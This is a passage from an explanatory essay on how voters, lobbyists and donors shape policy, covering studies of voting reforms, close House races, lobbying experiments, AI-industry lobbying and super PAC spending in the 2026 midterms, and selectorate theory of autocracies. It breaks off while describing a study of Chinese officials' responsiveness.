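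Gaining the vote can also provoke a reaction. In 1975 Congress extended the act to Texas, Arizona, Alaska and some counties elsewhere, mainly to protect voters who spoke languages other than English. *Political Power and Mortality* (Venkataramani, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) found that deaths of children under five then fell in the newly covered counties, among white and non-white children alike. But compared with other counties, deaths rose by about 3 percent among white adults over 50, and also rose among older non-white men. Incomes had grown for every group, so Venkataramani and colleagues suspect, on indirect evidence, that white residents felt their status was under threat and that some retaliated against non-white men. They also cite research showing that white voters mobilised in response to the act and that public services were cut in mostly non-white areas. Those cuts are hard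 to reconcile with the gains that Cascio and Washington found, although the paper's own figures also show public spending rising more where more non-white people lived.

### Votes that Brazil had failed to count

People can have the right to vote and still have no say if officials don't count their ballots. Until the late 1990s, Brazilians voting for legislators had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many people who could barely read left it blank or filled it in wrongly, and their votes did not count. Electronic machines then let voters type a number, see the candidate's photograph and confirm the choice.

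In 1998 Brazil had too few voting machines for every municipality, so it supplied them only to those with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below this cutoff, a method called *regression discontinuity*. A town with 41,000 voters is much like one with 40,000, so a sudden jump in valid votes at the cutoff must come from the machines. In a 2010 draft, Fujiwara estimated that the machines in effect gave the vote to 11 percent of the electorate, mostly people with little education.

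State governments pay for much of Brazil's health care, so Fujiwara then compared states. Those where most people lived in large municipalities got most of their voting machines in 1998, and the others caught up in 2002, when the whole country voted electronically. Health spending also rose earlier in the first group and later in the second. Faster growth in the more urban states could explain the early rise but not why the others caught up.

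Over eight years, the change raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, an increase of about a third. The share of mothers with little schooling who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, and the share of their babies born underweight fell by half a point. More educated mothers, whose votes had mostly counted already, saw no such improvements. The 2010 draft also found that voters elected more state legislators with little education, so part of the effect may have come from new politicians.

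According to *Free or fair elections?*, the machines also prevented officials from adding votes while counting paper ballots, and made it more attractive to cheat by voting more than once. Some of the shift in spending could therefore have come from officials no longer adding votes. But that would still mean politicians spent more on health care once they had to win real votes.

### Compulsory voting in Australia and Austria

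Compulsory voting brings in people who already have the right to vote but would otherwise stay at home. In Australia these were mostly working-class people, because the wealthy already voted at much higher rates. *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler 2013) estimates the effects of compulsory voting using the different times at which Australian states adopted it. Turnout rose by 24 percentage points, and the Labor Party's shares of votes and seats rose by 7 to 10 points.

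A short formula shows how different the new voters must have been:

**Change in a party's vote share = s × (N − O)**

Here *s* is the share of all votes that new voters cast, *N* is the party's support among them, and *O* is its support among existing voters. If turnout rose from 65 to 89 percent, new voters cast 27 percent of the votes. To gain 8 points, Labor must have had about 30 points more support among new voters than among existing ones. If 45 percent of existing voters backed Labor, roughly 75 percent of new voters did. This assumes that existing voters did not change their minds, although parties that suddenly needed working-class votes may have campaigned differently.

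The evidence on policy is weaker than the evidence on votes. Fowler compared Australia with other rich countries and found that pension spending rose after compulsory voting began. We would expect that if poorer people had gained influence, but this is only one country, and other changes particular to Australia in those years could have caused the rise.

In Austria, compulsory voting seems to have changed very little. Hoffman, León and Lombardi, in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, studied elections from 1949 to 2010, when Austria's nine states changed their rules at different times. Compulsory voting raised turnout by about 10 points but had no detectable effect on election results, how much governments spent or what they spent it on.

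The formula suggests why. If turnout rises from 80 to 90 percent and the new voters are only 5 points more likely to vote for a party than the old ones, the party gains about half a point. The additional Austrian voters tended to be uninformed, uninterested in politics and attached to no party. The World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016), a summary of the study, points out that there was no reason to expect them to want different things from other voters, unlike the women in Miller's study or the poorer Brazilians in Fujiwara's.

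An average effect of zero could also mean that opposite effects cancelled out. Klien, Melki and Pickering studied Austrian towns' education budgets after the country stopped requiring people to vote in parliamentary elections. Spending fell in towns where elderly people made up more than 21 percent of the electorate. Where their share was smaller, the researchers argue, lower turnout helped the young and rich instead.

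In Brazil, compulsory voting raised turnout more among better-off people than among poorer people. *Compulsory Voting Can Increase Political Inequality* (Cepaluni and Hidalgo 2016) used records on 140 million Brazilians to compare people just above and below the ages at which voting becomes compulsory and then optional again. A likely reason for the difference is that Brazilians who don't vote can have trouble getting a passport or a government job, and poorer people are less likely to apply for either.

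### What very close elections reveal

All of these reforms changed who voted. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004), Lee, Moretti and Butler used close races for the US House of Representatives to find out how much control an existing electorate has over its politicians.

Downs expected competition for votes to pull both parties towards the centre. But a candidate with strong views can promise moderation and abandon it after winning. If voters know this, the promise wins no votes, and the candidate may as well run on those views. Voters can then choose between two politicians but cannot change the policies either would pursue.

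Comparing ordinary Democratic and Republican districts would not settle the matter, because Massachusetts and Alabama differ in far more than the party of their representatives. But when a candidate wins by a handful of votes, rain or a traffic jam could have changed the result, so districts that Democrats barely won should resemble districts they barely lost. Lee and colleagues examined 915 races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 percent of the vote. The districts Democrats won and those they lost were similar in income, education, region, and their previous representatives' voting records.

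The winning party then has an advantage in the next election because it holds the seat, so a close race makes one party the next favourite more or less at random. If fear of losing keeps politicians moderate, the favourite can vote more as it likes, and the underdog has to move towards the other side.

Lee and colleagues measured representatives' votes with a score from the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action. The score runs from 0 to 100 (most liberal) and covers about 20 prominent votes in each two-year Congress. The table shows how they separated the two effects.

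| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gap in score between Democrats and Republicans who barely won | 47.6 points |
| Increase in a party's chance of winning next time if it barely won this time | 0.48 |
| Gap expected after the next election if politicians ignore their chances of winning (47.6 × 0.48) | 22.8 points |
| Actual gap after the next election | 21.2 points |
| Part of the gap that comes from politicians changing position | −1.6 points |

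If politicians had adjusted to their chances of winning, the actual gap would have been larger than 22.8 points. It was slightly smaller, by an amount that chance could easily explain. The result was similar in each decade and with other measures of how representatives voted, including one based on all recorded votes. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button, 2018) found the same with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012.

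Voters in a closely divided district therefore get one of two representatives whose scores are almost 48 points apart, and neither is likely to be close to the voter in the middle. If voters change their minds a month after the election, the representative has little reason to follow, and they must wait for the next election to choose someone else. Matsusaka's referendum evidence supports the same conclusion, since legislators mostly voted according to their own ideology.

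Voters can still move Congress as a whole a long way. Suppose 100 closely divided districts elect 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and a small shift in opinion then gives ten Republican seats to Democrats. The average score of the 100 representatives rises by almost 5 points, even if no politician changes position.

However, the test compares districts with each other, so it would miss a change that affected all of them equally. If the whole country became more conservative and every representative moved 5 points to the right in response, the gap between districts would stay the same. The result is therefore compatible with the finding in *Dynamic Representation* that House members changed their positions as the national mood changed. The test would also miss moderation that did not depend on which candidate was the favourite, such as both candidates in every close district moving the same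 distance towards the centre. Lee and colleagues also point out that voters may have more influence over politicians' positions in primaries, where parties choose their candidates.

### Why a group can matter when one voter does not

Giving women or poor Brazilians a vote that counted seems to have changed state health budgets considerably, even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election and few voters can describe those budgets.

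The difference is that everyone in the group gains a vote at once. Suppose that a million people join an electorate of 10 million, and that 70 percent of them will vote for whichever party builds more clinics and the rest for its rival. That party gains a net 400,000 votes, enough to decide many elections. The new voters don't have to expect their own votes to matter, and most don't need to know what a clinic costs. Politicians only need to know that people without clinics now have votes.

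Studies that compare opinion with policy one proposal at a time can miss this kind of influence. Gilens's slopes measure whether proposals did better when the poor liked them more, but everyone in his data lived under the same voting rules, so we can't tell from them how much worse the poor would do without the vote. A group could have schools because it votes, even if it has little effect on which bills pass this year.

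George Wallace changed much more than the House members in close races, probably because the Voting Rights Act changed who voted, while the close races changed only a party's chances with the same voters. The decisions were also different. A representative who votes for a gun law disappoints everyone who opposes it, but a governor can pave roads in both Black and white neighbourhoods. Cascio and Washington suggest that this is why Black voters could benefit without being a majority.

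These cases are weaker evidence about ordinary years. Women were about half of all adults, and Brazil's voting machines in effect added a tenth of the electorate within a few years. The electorate doesn't change that much between most elections, and a group that already votes may gain much less from a small rise in turnout than it did from getting the vote. Most of the evidence also concerns popular services such as schools and clinics, so we can learn little from it about obscure policies, like a tax clause that only one company has read. And governments often had their own reasons for extending the vote, which could have led them to change policy anyway. This is less of a concern in Brazil, where the timing of the machines' introduction depended on an arbitrary cutoff.

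Voters may also be protecting what they already have, which would not show up as a change in policy in an ordinary year. This effect would become visible if they lost the vote, as Black Southerners did from 1890 onwards, when their states introduced literacy tests, poll taxes and other barriers. For the next fifty years, fewer than one in ten were registered. Historical research that Cascio and Washington cite found that funding for Black schools fell sharply after Black Southerners lost the vote.

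## Lobbyists, donors and what legislators hear

Between elections, legislators settle hundreds of questions that most voters never notice, and on those they hear mainly from people with a reason to contact them. Downs expected a company with millions of dollars at stake to contact legislators more than a voter with a few dollars at stake. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why this imbalance persists even when the voters' combined stake equals the company's.

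### Why ten firms can out-organise 100 million people

Suppose a proposed rule would cost each of 100 million people $1 and give ten firms $10 million each, so the public would lose the same $100 million that the firms gain. Either side could spend $500,000 on a campaign that would shift the rule's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points in that side's favour. The table shows what that campaign would be worth to one member of the public, to one of the ten firms, and to one small firm if the $100 million went to 10,000 small firms instead.

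| Group | Stake per member | Value of the campaign to each member | Would one member pay for it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large firms | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| 10,000 small firms | $10,000 | $1,000 | No |
| 100 million people | $1 | 10 cents | No |

The campaign is worth $10 million to each group as a whole, 20 times its cost. Yet only the large firms are likely to run it, because any one of them would gain more than it spent even if the other nine paid nothing. In the other two groups, each member does best by letting others pay. Collecting half a cent from each of 100 million people would also cost far more than the $500,000 it raised.

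Olson's argument therefore implies that the advantage goes to whichever side's stakes are concentrated in a few people or firms. Ten thousand shopkeepers have almost as much trouble organising as the public does, and may lose to a single supermarket chain.

Large groups do organise. Olson argued that they manage it by offering something only members can get. The American Medical Association gave doctors a journal and help with malpractice suits, and many unions made membership a condition of the job. The theory explains environmental groups less well, because their members pay dues for clean air that they would breathe anyway. Some people act on conviction. Politicians can also organise voters by telling them about the rule at the next election, though few voters would change sides over a dollar.

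### What donors and lobbyists get

Donors and legislators tend to agree already, so a link between donations and votes doesn't prove that the money bought anything. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. It told randomly selected offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents.

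The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the visitors in 12.5 percent of the offices that knew about the donations and 2.4 percent of those that did not. Including other senior aides raises the figures to 18.8 and 5.5 percent. These percentages are based on fewer than 20 meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain, and only one group took part. In an earlier experiment, Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva (2000) asked congressional staff to schedule invented meeting requests. The staff favoured constituents and gave no advantage to political action committees, which channel donations to candidates. But they knew researchers were watching, so Kalla and Broockman's experiment, in which staff did not know, is the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

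Experiments disagree on whether lobbying changes legislators' positions. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and colleagues worked with a professional lobbyist in a state legislature. Legislators whom the lobbyist met socially were more likely to back the lobbyist's policy in public than those met in their offices or not at all. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect.

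Ordinary constituents have also had some success lobbying legislators. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly assigned which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and estimated that the calls raised a legislator's chance of supporting it by about 12 percentage points. Because few people call about most bills, a small number of calls may carry a lot of weight, and legislators hear from a skewed sample of their districts.

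### What legislators believe their constituents want

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators vote differently when they know what their constituents think. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008, then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. The survey gave them no new reason to care about opinion in their districts, so at least some of the mismatch between votes and opinion had come from not knowing what constituents wanted.

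Politicians also tend to think their constituents are more conservative than they are. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislators and candidates to estimate support in their districts for policies on nine issues. Politicians of both parties overestimated conservatism, but Republicans made larger errors, of more than 20 points on some questions, such as background checks for gun buyers. Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators in those years, which Broockman and Skovron suspect skewed the politicians' estimates.

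American partisanship cannot be the whole explanation. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative their voters were.

An error like this can produce the pattern that Lax and Phillips found in the states, where policy follows opinion but often misses the majority. If every member of a legislature tried to vote with the majority but underestimated support for liberal policies by 15 points, a liberal policy would need more than 65 percent support to pass, while a conservative one could pass with 36 percent. More popular policies would still be more likely to pass.

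Members of Congress rely on staff to tell them what constituents think. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). The aides, too, misjudged constituents' opinions, and tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. Those who relied most on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. In an experiment within the survey, aides were more inclined to treat a letter from a business as representative of the district than one from ordinary constituents. About 45 percent said they had changed their minds about legislation after a group gave money to their boss. Only about 100 aides answered, roughly one in ten of those invited, so the percentages could be well off for Congress as a whole.

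Offering legislators better information may not correct their misperceptions of public opinion. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 legislators a website with estimates of opinion in their districts. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards. New Mexico's legislators had received a figure about a decision they were about to make, whereas the website covered familiar national issues on which most politicians had already taken sides. Politicians probably learn most from polls when they have not yet made up their minds.

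### Whether the richer side wins

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors found that the side with more money does not win most of the time, even if access and information both favour organised interests. They took a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington between 1999 and 2002, interviewed people on every side, and followed each issue for four years. The correlations between a side's resources and its success were all weak. Policy did not change on about six in ten of the issues.

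Part of the reason is that wealthy interests often oppose each other. Hospitals lobby against insurers, and a large company may join a coalition with a small charity. Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that existing law already reflects earlier lobbying. If wealthy interests won most of what they wanted in 1985, they only needed to block change in 1999, and new spending would predict little even though money had shaped the law. The study's sample also favours contested issues, because issues with more lobbyists were more likely to be selected. It would rarely include a tax clause that one company wanted and nobody else noticed.

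Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that companies would give far more if donations bought policy. They reviewed about 40 studies of donations and congressional votes, and in three out of four cases the donations had no significant effect or appeared to work in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donors give for the same reason people give to charity, because they like taking part.

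Political spending has grown since 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend without limit on elections. Advertising for the 2026 midterms alone passed $11 billion. But that is small compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion, so it remains a puzzle why donors don't spend more.

Other researchers have found enormous returns in particular cases. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. They calculated that companies that lobbied for the law saved about $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. That is the return on lobbying only if the lobbying got the law passed. The researchers also chose the law after it had passed, so their estimate doesn't account for money companies spend on lobbying that fails.

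Karam Kang's study of energy legislation, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), includes the failures. Kang estimated that lobbying had only a tiny effect on whether a policy passed, but that its average return was still more than 130 percent. A simple formula makes sense of this:

**Return = (change in chance of passing × value of the policy − cost) ÷ cost**

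If a policy is worth $2.3 billion to an industry, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, the lobbying is worth $2.3 million on average, a return of 130 percent. Researchers would need millions of comparable policies to detect so small an effect, and Baumgartner and colleagues had 98. The weak correlations they found are therefore compatible with lobbying being a very good investment, though harder to reconcile with the idea that business can simply buy the laws it wants.

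The best causal evidence on election spending comes from the 2010 Supreme Court decision, which forced about half the states to lift their restrictions on corporate spending. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (2021), Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines compared these states with those that had no such restrictions. Policy in the affected states became more favorable to companies on matters such as taxes and lawsuits, but did not shift on issues that companies had little stake in. The size of the effect is uncertain because other things also changed in those states around 2010, when Republicans won many legislatures.

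### Quiet issues and noisy ones

Averages over all issues may hide where business has the most power. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business power depends on *salience*, or how much attention the public gives an issue. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect who controls large companies, but few voters follow them. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whether the left or the right was in power. But when executive pay angered the public, politicians acted against managers' wishes.

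When an issue gets little public attention, a minister has little to fear from voters and needs advice from people who understand the subject, most of whom work in the industry. Journalists call the same people. Once the public is paying attention, a politician can win votes by opposing business, and the industry's expertise matters less. Mark Smith reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). The issues that most united business were mostly prominent ones, and on those Congress followed public opinion and election results more than business lobbying.

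This helps explain how Enns could find both a steady positive slope for business groups and a large one for the public. It also suggests that his figures miss some of business's influence, because pollsters seldom ask about issues that get little public attention.

Public attention does not guarantee that legislators will follow majority opinion, however. In 2013, after a mass shooting at a school, the US Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers that nearly nine in ten Americans supported. A committed minority and the rule that most bills need 60 votes were enough to block them. Whether an issue gets attention is also not a matter of chance. A company that can keep a question out of the news has the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described, and will leave no record of a fight.

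### What the super-rich want

Gilens suspected that much of the influence he attributed to the affluent belonged to far richer people. The Chicago survey that Enns cites gives some idea of what such people want. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people for it and reported the results in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013).

The wealthy disagreed with the public most over what government should do for people with less money. Thirty-five percent of the wealthy thought the government should spend whatever was necessary to give every child a really good public school, compared with 87 percent of the public. Forty percent wanted a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78 percent of the public.

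They were also very active in politics. About two-thirds had given money, and nearly half had contacted a congressional office in the previous six months. A little under half of the contacts they described concerned fairly narrow economic interests of their own, such as the treatment of a particular bank. Culpepper would expect them to succeed on such questions, but the survey could not test whether they did.

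Billionaires are too few and too private to survey in this way. For *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Seawright and Matthew Lacombe instead searched ten years of public statements by the 100 richest Americans. Most had said little or nothing about taxes or Social Security, even though many gave money to politicians and groups with strong positions on both. Voters can hardly react to this spending if they don't know about it.

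The super-rich don't all want the same things. In a 2019 article, Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology company founders and executives. The respondents supported taxing the rich about as much as most Democrats did, but their views on regulating business were closer to those of Republicans. No one has yet compared what multimillionaires and billionaires want with a long list of policies, as Gilens did for the affluent, so the size of their influence is unknown.

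### Lobbying over AI

AI policy is a current test of these ideas, because a handful of companies have an enormous stake in it and the public has recently started paying attention. A Council on Foreign Relations article on the AI backlash reports that 26 percent of American voters felt positive about AI and 46 percent felt negative. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. Like polls on spending, these are a better guide to the direction people want policy to take than to the details they want in a law.

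Lobbying on AI grew quickly. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone who reported the subject even once, so it is a better measure of how many industries AI touches than of the strength of AI companies. But AI companies also increased their own lobbying. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million in a year, and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies, together with Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

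Some groups on the other side were well organised. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2025, and that a society representing songwriters and music publishers spent more than Anthropic or Apple. Music companies have a concentrated stake in copyright, so Olson would expect them to organise. He would expect much less organising from office workers who might lose their jobs to AI in several years, unless they already belonged to a union.

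The companies' main goal in 2025 was to stop states from regulating AI. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year, and the companies preferred one set of rules to fifty. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a huge budget bill. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Amelia Minkin of the campaign group Issue One, though they had many other interests in Washington. State officials of both parties protested, the ban became news, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

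This fits Culpepper's argument well. The clause was a quiet issue while it sat deep in a budget bill, and it failed once it became a noisy one. But the companies then got part of what they wanted from President Trump, who signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Michael Beckel of Issue One described the order to Raw Story as "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order defied voters in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states.

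Trump's order could not repeal state AI laws, but it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money. California and New York had already passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models. The companies' money is only one possible reason Trump signed the order. He may also have acted out of conviction or concern about China.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

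The industry's political spending then moved to elections, mainly through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national law overriding state laws. It received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Its rival, Public First, wanted stricter safety rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in Public First's network, though according to Matt Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the company stipulated that its money could not go to elections.

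The contest therefore set AI companies and investors against each other as well as against the public. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted more regulation, including some funded by unions and technology workers, spent $44.4 million. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million.

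The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. Its spending may still have helped it if other legislators were discouraged from writing AI bills.

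In the November election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive races and its candidates lost all three. In the largest, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats that Public First supported won, but most of its Republicans lost.

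Public First, which supports AI safety, backed candidates from both parties, but their results split by party in a year when Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans. That split is the best reason not to treat the election as a judgment on AI money. Gage also cautions that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. A candidate who lost after heavy spending might have lost by more without it.

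Win rates are no better as evidence, because donors choose which races to fund. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency-industry super PAC that AI donors have copied, advertised that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money spent on a sure winner does little to change who sits in Congress, so it makes more sense as a way to earn the winner's goodwill. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that such goodwill helps donors get meetings.

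The advertisements seldom gave voters a chance to judge AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First did much the same. All of them were trying to influence AI policy, which gets little public attention, by campaigning on issues that get more. A voter who liked the Utah ad might have helped to elect an opponent of AI regulation without knowing it.

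Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success at least partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim seems closer to the truth, because people can call several things a major factor, and most would have voted for the same party anyway.

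Voters were much clearer when they could decide a question directly. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes how Edgewater, Florida, for instance, put a ban in its city charter. Residents get the noise and the power lines while the benefits go elsewhere, so the harm is concentrated enough for them to organise. They also didn't depend on a legislator understanding their views correctly. But towns hold such votes where opposition is already strong, so the results overstate opposition in the country as a whole.

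By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters had backed such rules. Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman with her own AI bill, so she has an interest in reading the election result that way. Hashim expects a strong law in early 2027, partly because members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs after its defeats. Such a law would still need President Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but expects differences between state laws to remain.

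A law would also leave many details to settle later, such as which models it covers, who tests them and what counts as passing. Federal agencies usually decide such details after inviting public comments, most of which come from organised interests. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, found that agencies were more likely to change their draft rules in the direction business commenters wanted. Voters who had made AI a prominent issue in the November election would have to keep following it through months of technical drafting, while the companies would have lobbyists working on it full time.

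## Autocracies: influence without free elections

A senator who sides with lobbyists on an issue that gets little public attention still has to face voters eventually. Most of the world's people live under governments that have much less to fear from voters. Comparing those governments with democracies is one way to find out how much elections add to popular control.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

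| Kind of regime | Elections | Countries | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty elections for the national leader or parliament | 35 | 2.3 billion | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | 3.8 billion | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections, with weaker courts, legislatures or civil liberties | 56 | 1.6 billion | 19% |
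| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, with strong limits on the government | 31 | 0.6 billion | 7% |

The categories depend on the judgement of country experts, and 21 countries are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. A few large countries also strongly affect the totals. Our World in Data puts the number of people with democratic rights at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. India is classed as an electoral autocracy, yet its ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024, so voters in such a system can still weaken a government. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, mainly because checks on the president weakened, while its elections scored about as well as before.

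### Whom a ruler has to please

Even a dictator needs generals, police chiefs or party bosses to carry out orders, and any of them could back someone else. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) start from this dependence in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. Their *selectorate theory* assumes that leaders want to stay in office and will look after the people who can keep them there.

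The theory describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate*, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, W, is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is roughly half the voters, or fewer under some electoral rules. In a one-party state, S might be millions of party members and W a few dozen senior officials.

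Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the people they choose. Or they can provide public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, which benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000 who can either buy a public good worth $20 to every resident or divide the money among supporters.

| Supporters needed (W) | Private reward for each | Value of the public good to each | What supporters prefer |
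|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $20 | Private rewards |
| 50 | $20 | $20 | No preference |
| 100 | $10 | $20 | The public good |

In a country of 1,000 people, the public good is worth $20,000 in total, or 20 times its cost. A leader who depends on only ten people will hand out the cash anyway.

The size of the selectorate affects how much of the money the leader can keep. A supporter who helps a rival to take over may not get a lasting place in the rival's coalition, since the rival can choose from the whole selectorate. In the model, the chance of a place is W/S. Suppose that ten supporters expect to receive *g* dollars a year each for ten years. A rival offers each of them $100 in the first year, and would then pay *g* a year to whoever was in the new coalition. Staying loyal is worth 10*g*, and switching is worth 100 + 9 × (W/S) × *g*. To keep a supporter, the leader has to pay at least:

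**g = 100 ÷ (10 − 9 × W/S)**

If the selectorate has 20 members, W/S is a half, each supporter costs about $18 a year, and the leader keeps about $820 of the $1,000. If it has 10,000 members, each supporter costs about $10 and the leader keeps about $900. A dictator therefore has a reason to give millions of people a nominal say while depending on very few of them, which may help explain why so many autocracies hold elections.

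In this model, people outside the coalition get public goods only because the leader cannot exclude them. If the generals want clean air in the capital, everyone else there gets clean air too. This is coincidental representation, which would end if the generals moved away.

The theory is hard to test by comparing countries, because those with large winning coalitions usually also have a free press and independent courts. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow and colleagues (2008) accepted a criticism of how they had statistically separated coalition size from these other institutions, but maintained that coalition size does predict the provision of public goods. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith instead compared districts within Tanzania. Districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road building, while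 those where the president needed more got better access to health care and electricity. This supports the theory if roads count as private goods. The study classifies them that way, but that is questionable because anyone can drive on most roads.

The basic model also leaves out people who have no say in choosing the leader but could riot or strike. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, adds the threat of revolt. A leader facing that threat can provide more public goods or suppress freedoms that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly. China's government has done some of both. A leader's choice depends partly on where the government gets its money.

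### What makes Chinese officials reply

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request for help on the official websites of 2,103 Chinese counties. The supposed writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school. He said he had applied for *dibao*, a benefit for people on very low incomes, but a neighbourhood committee had told him he was not eligible.

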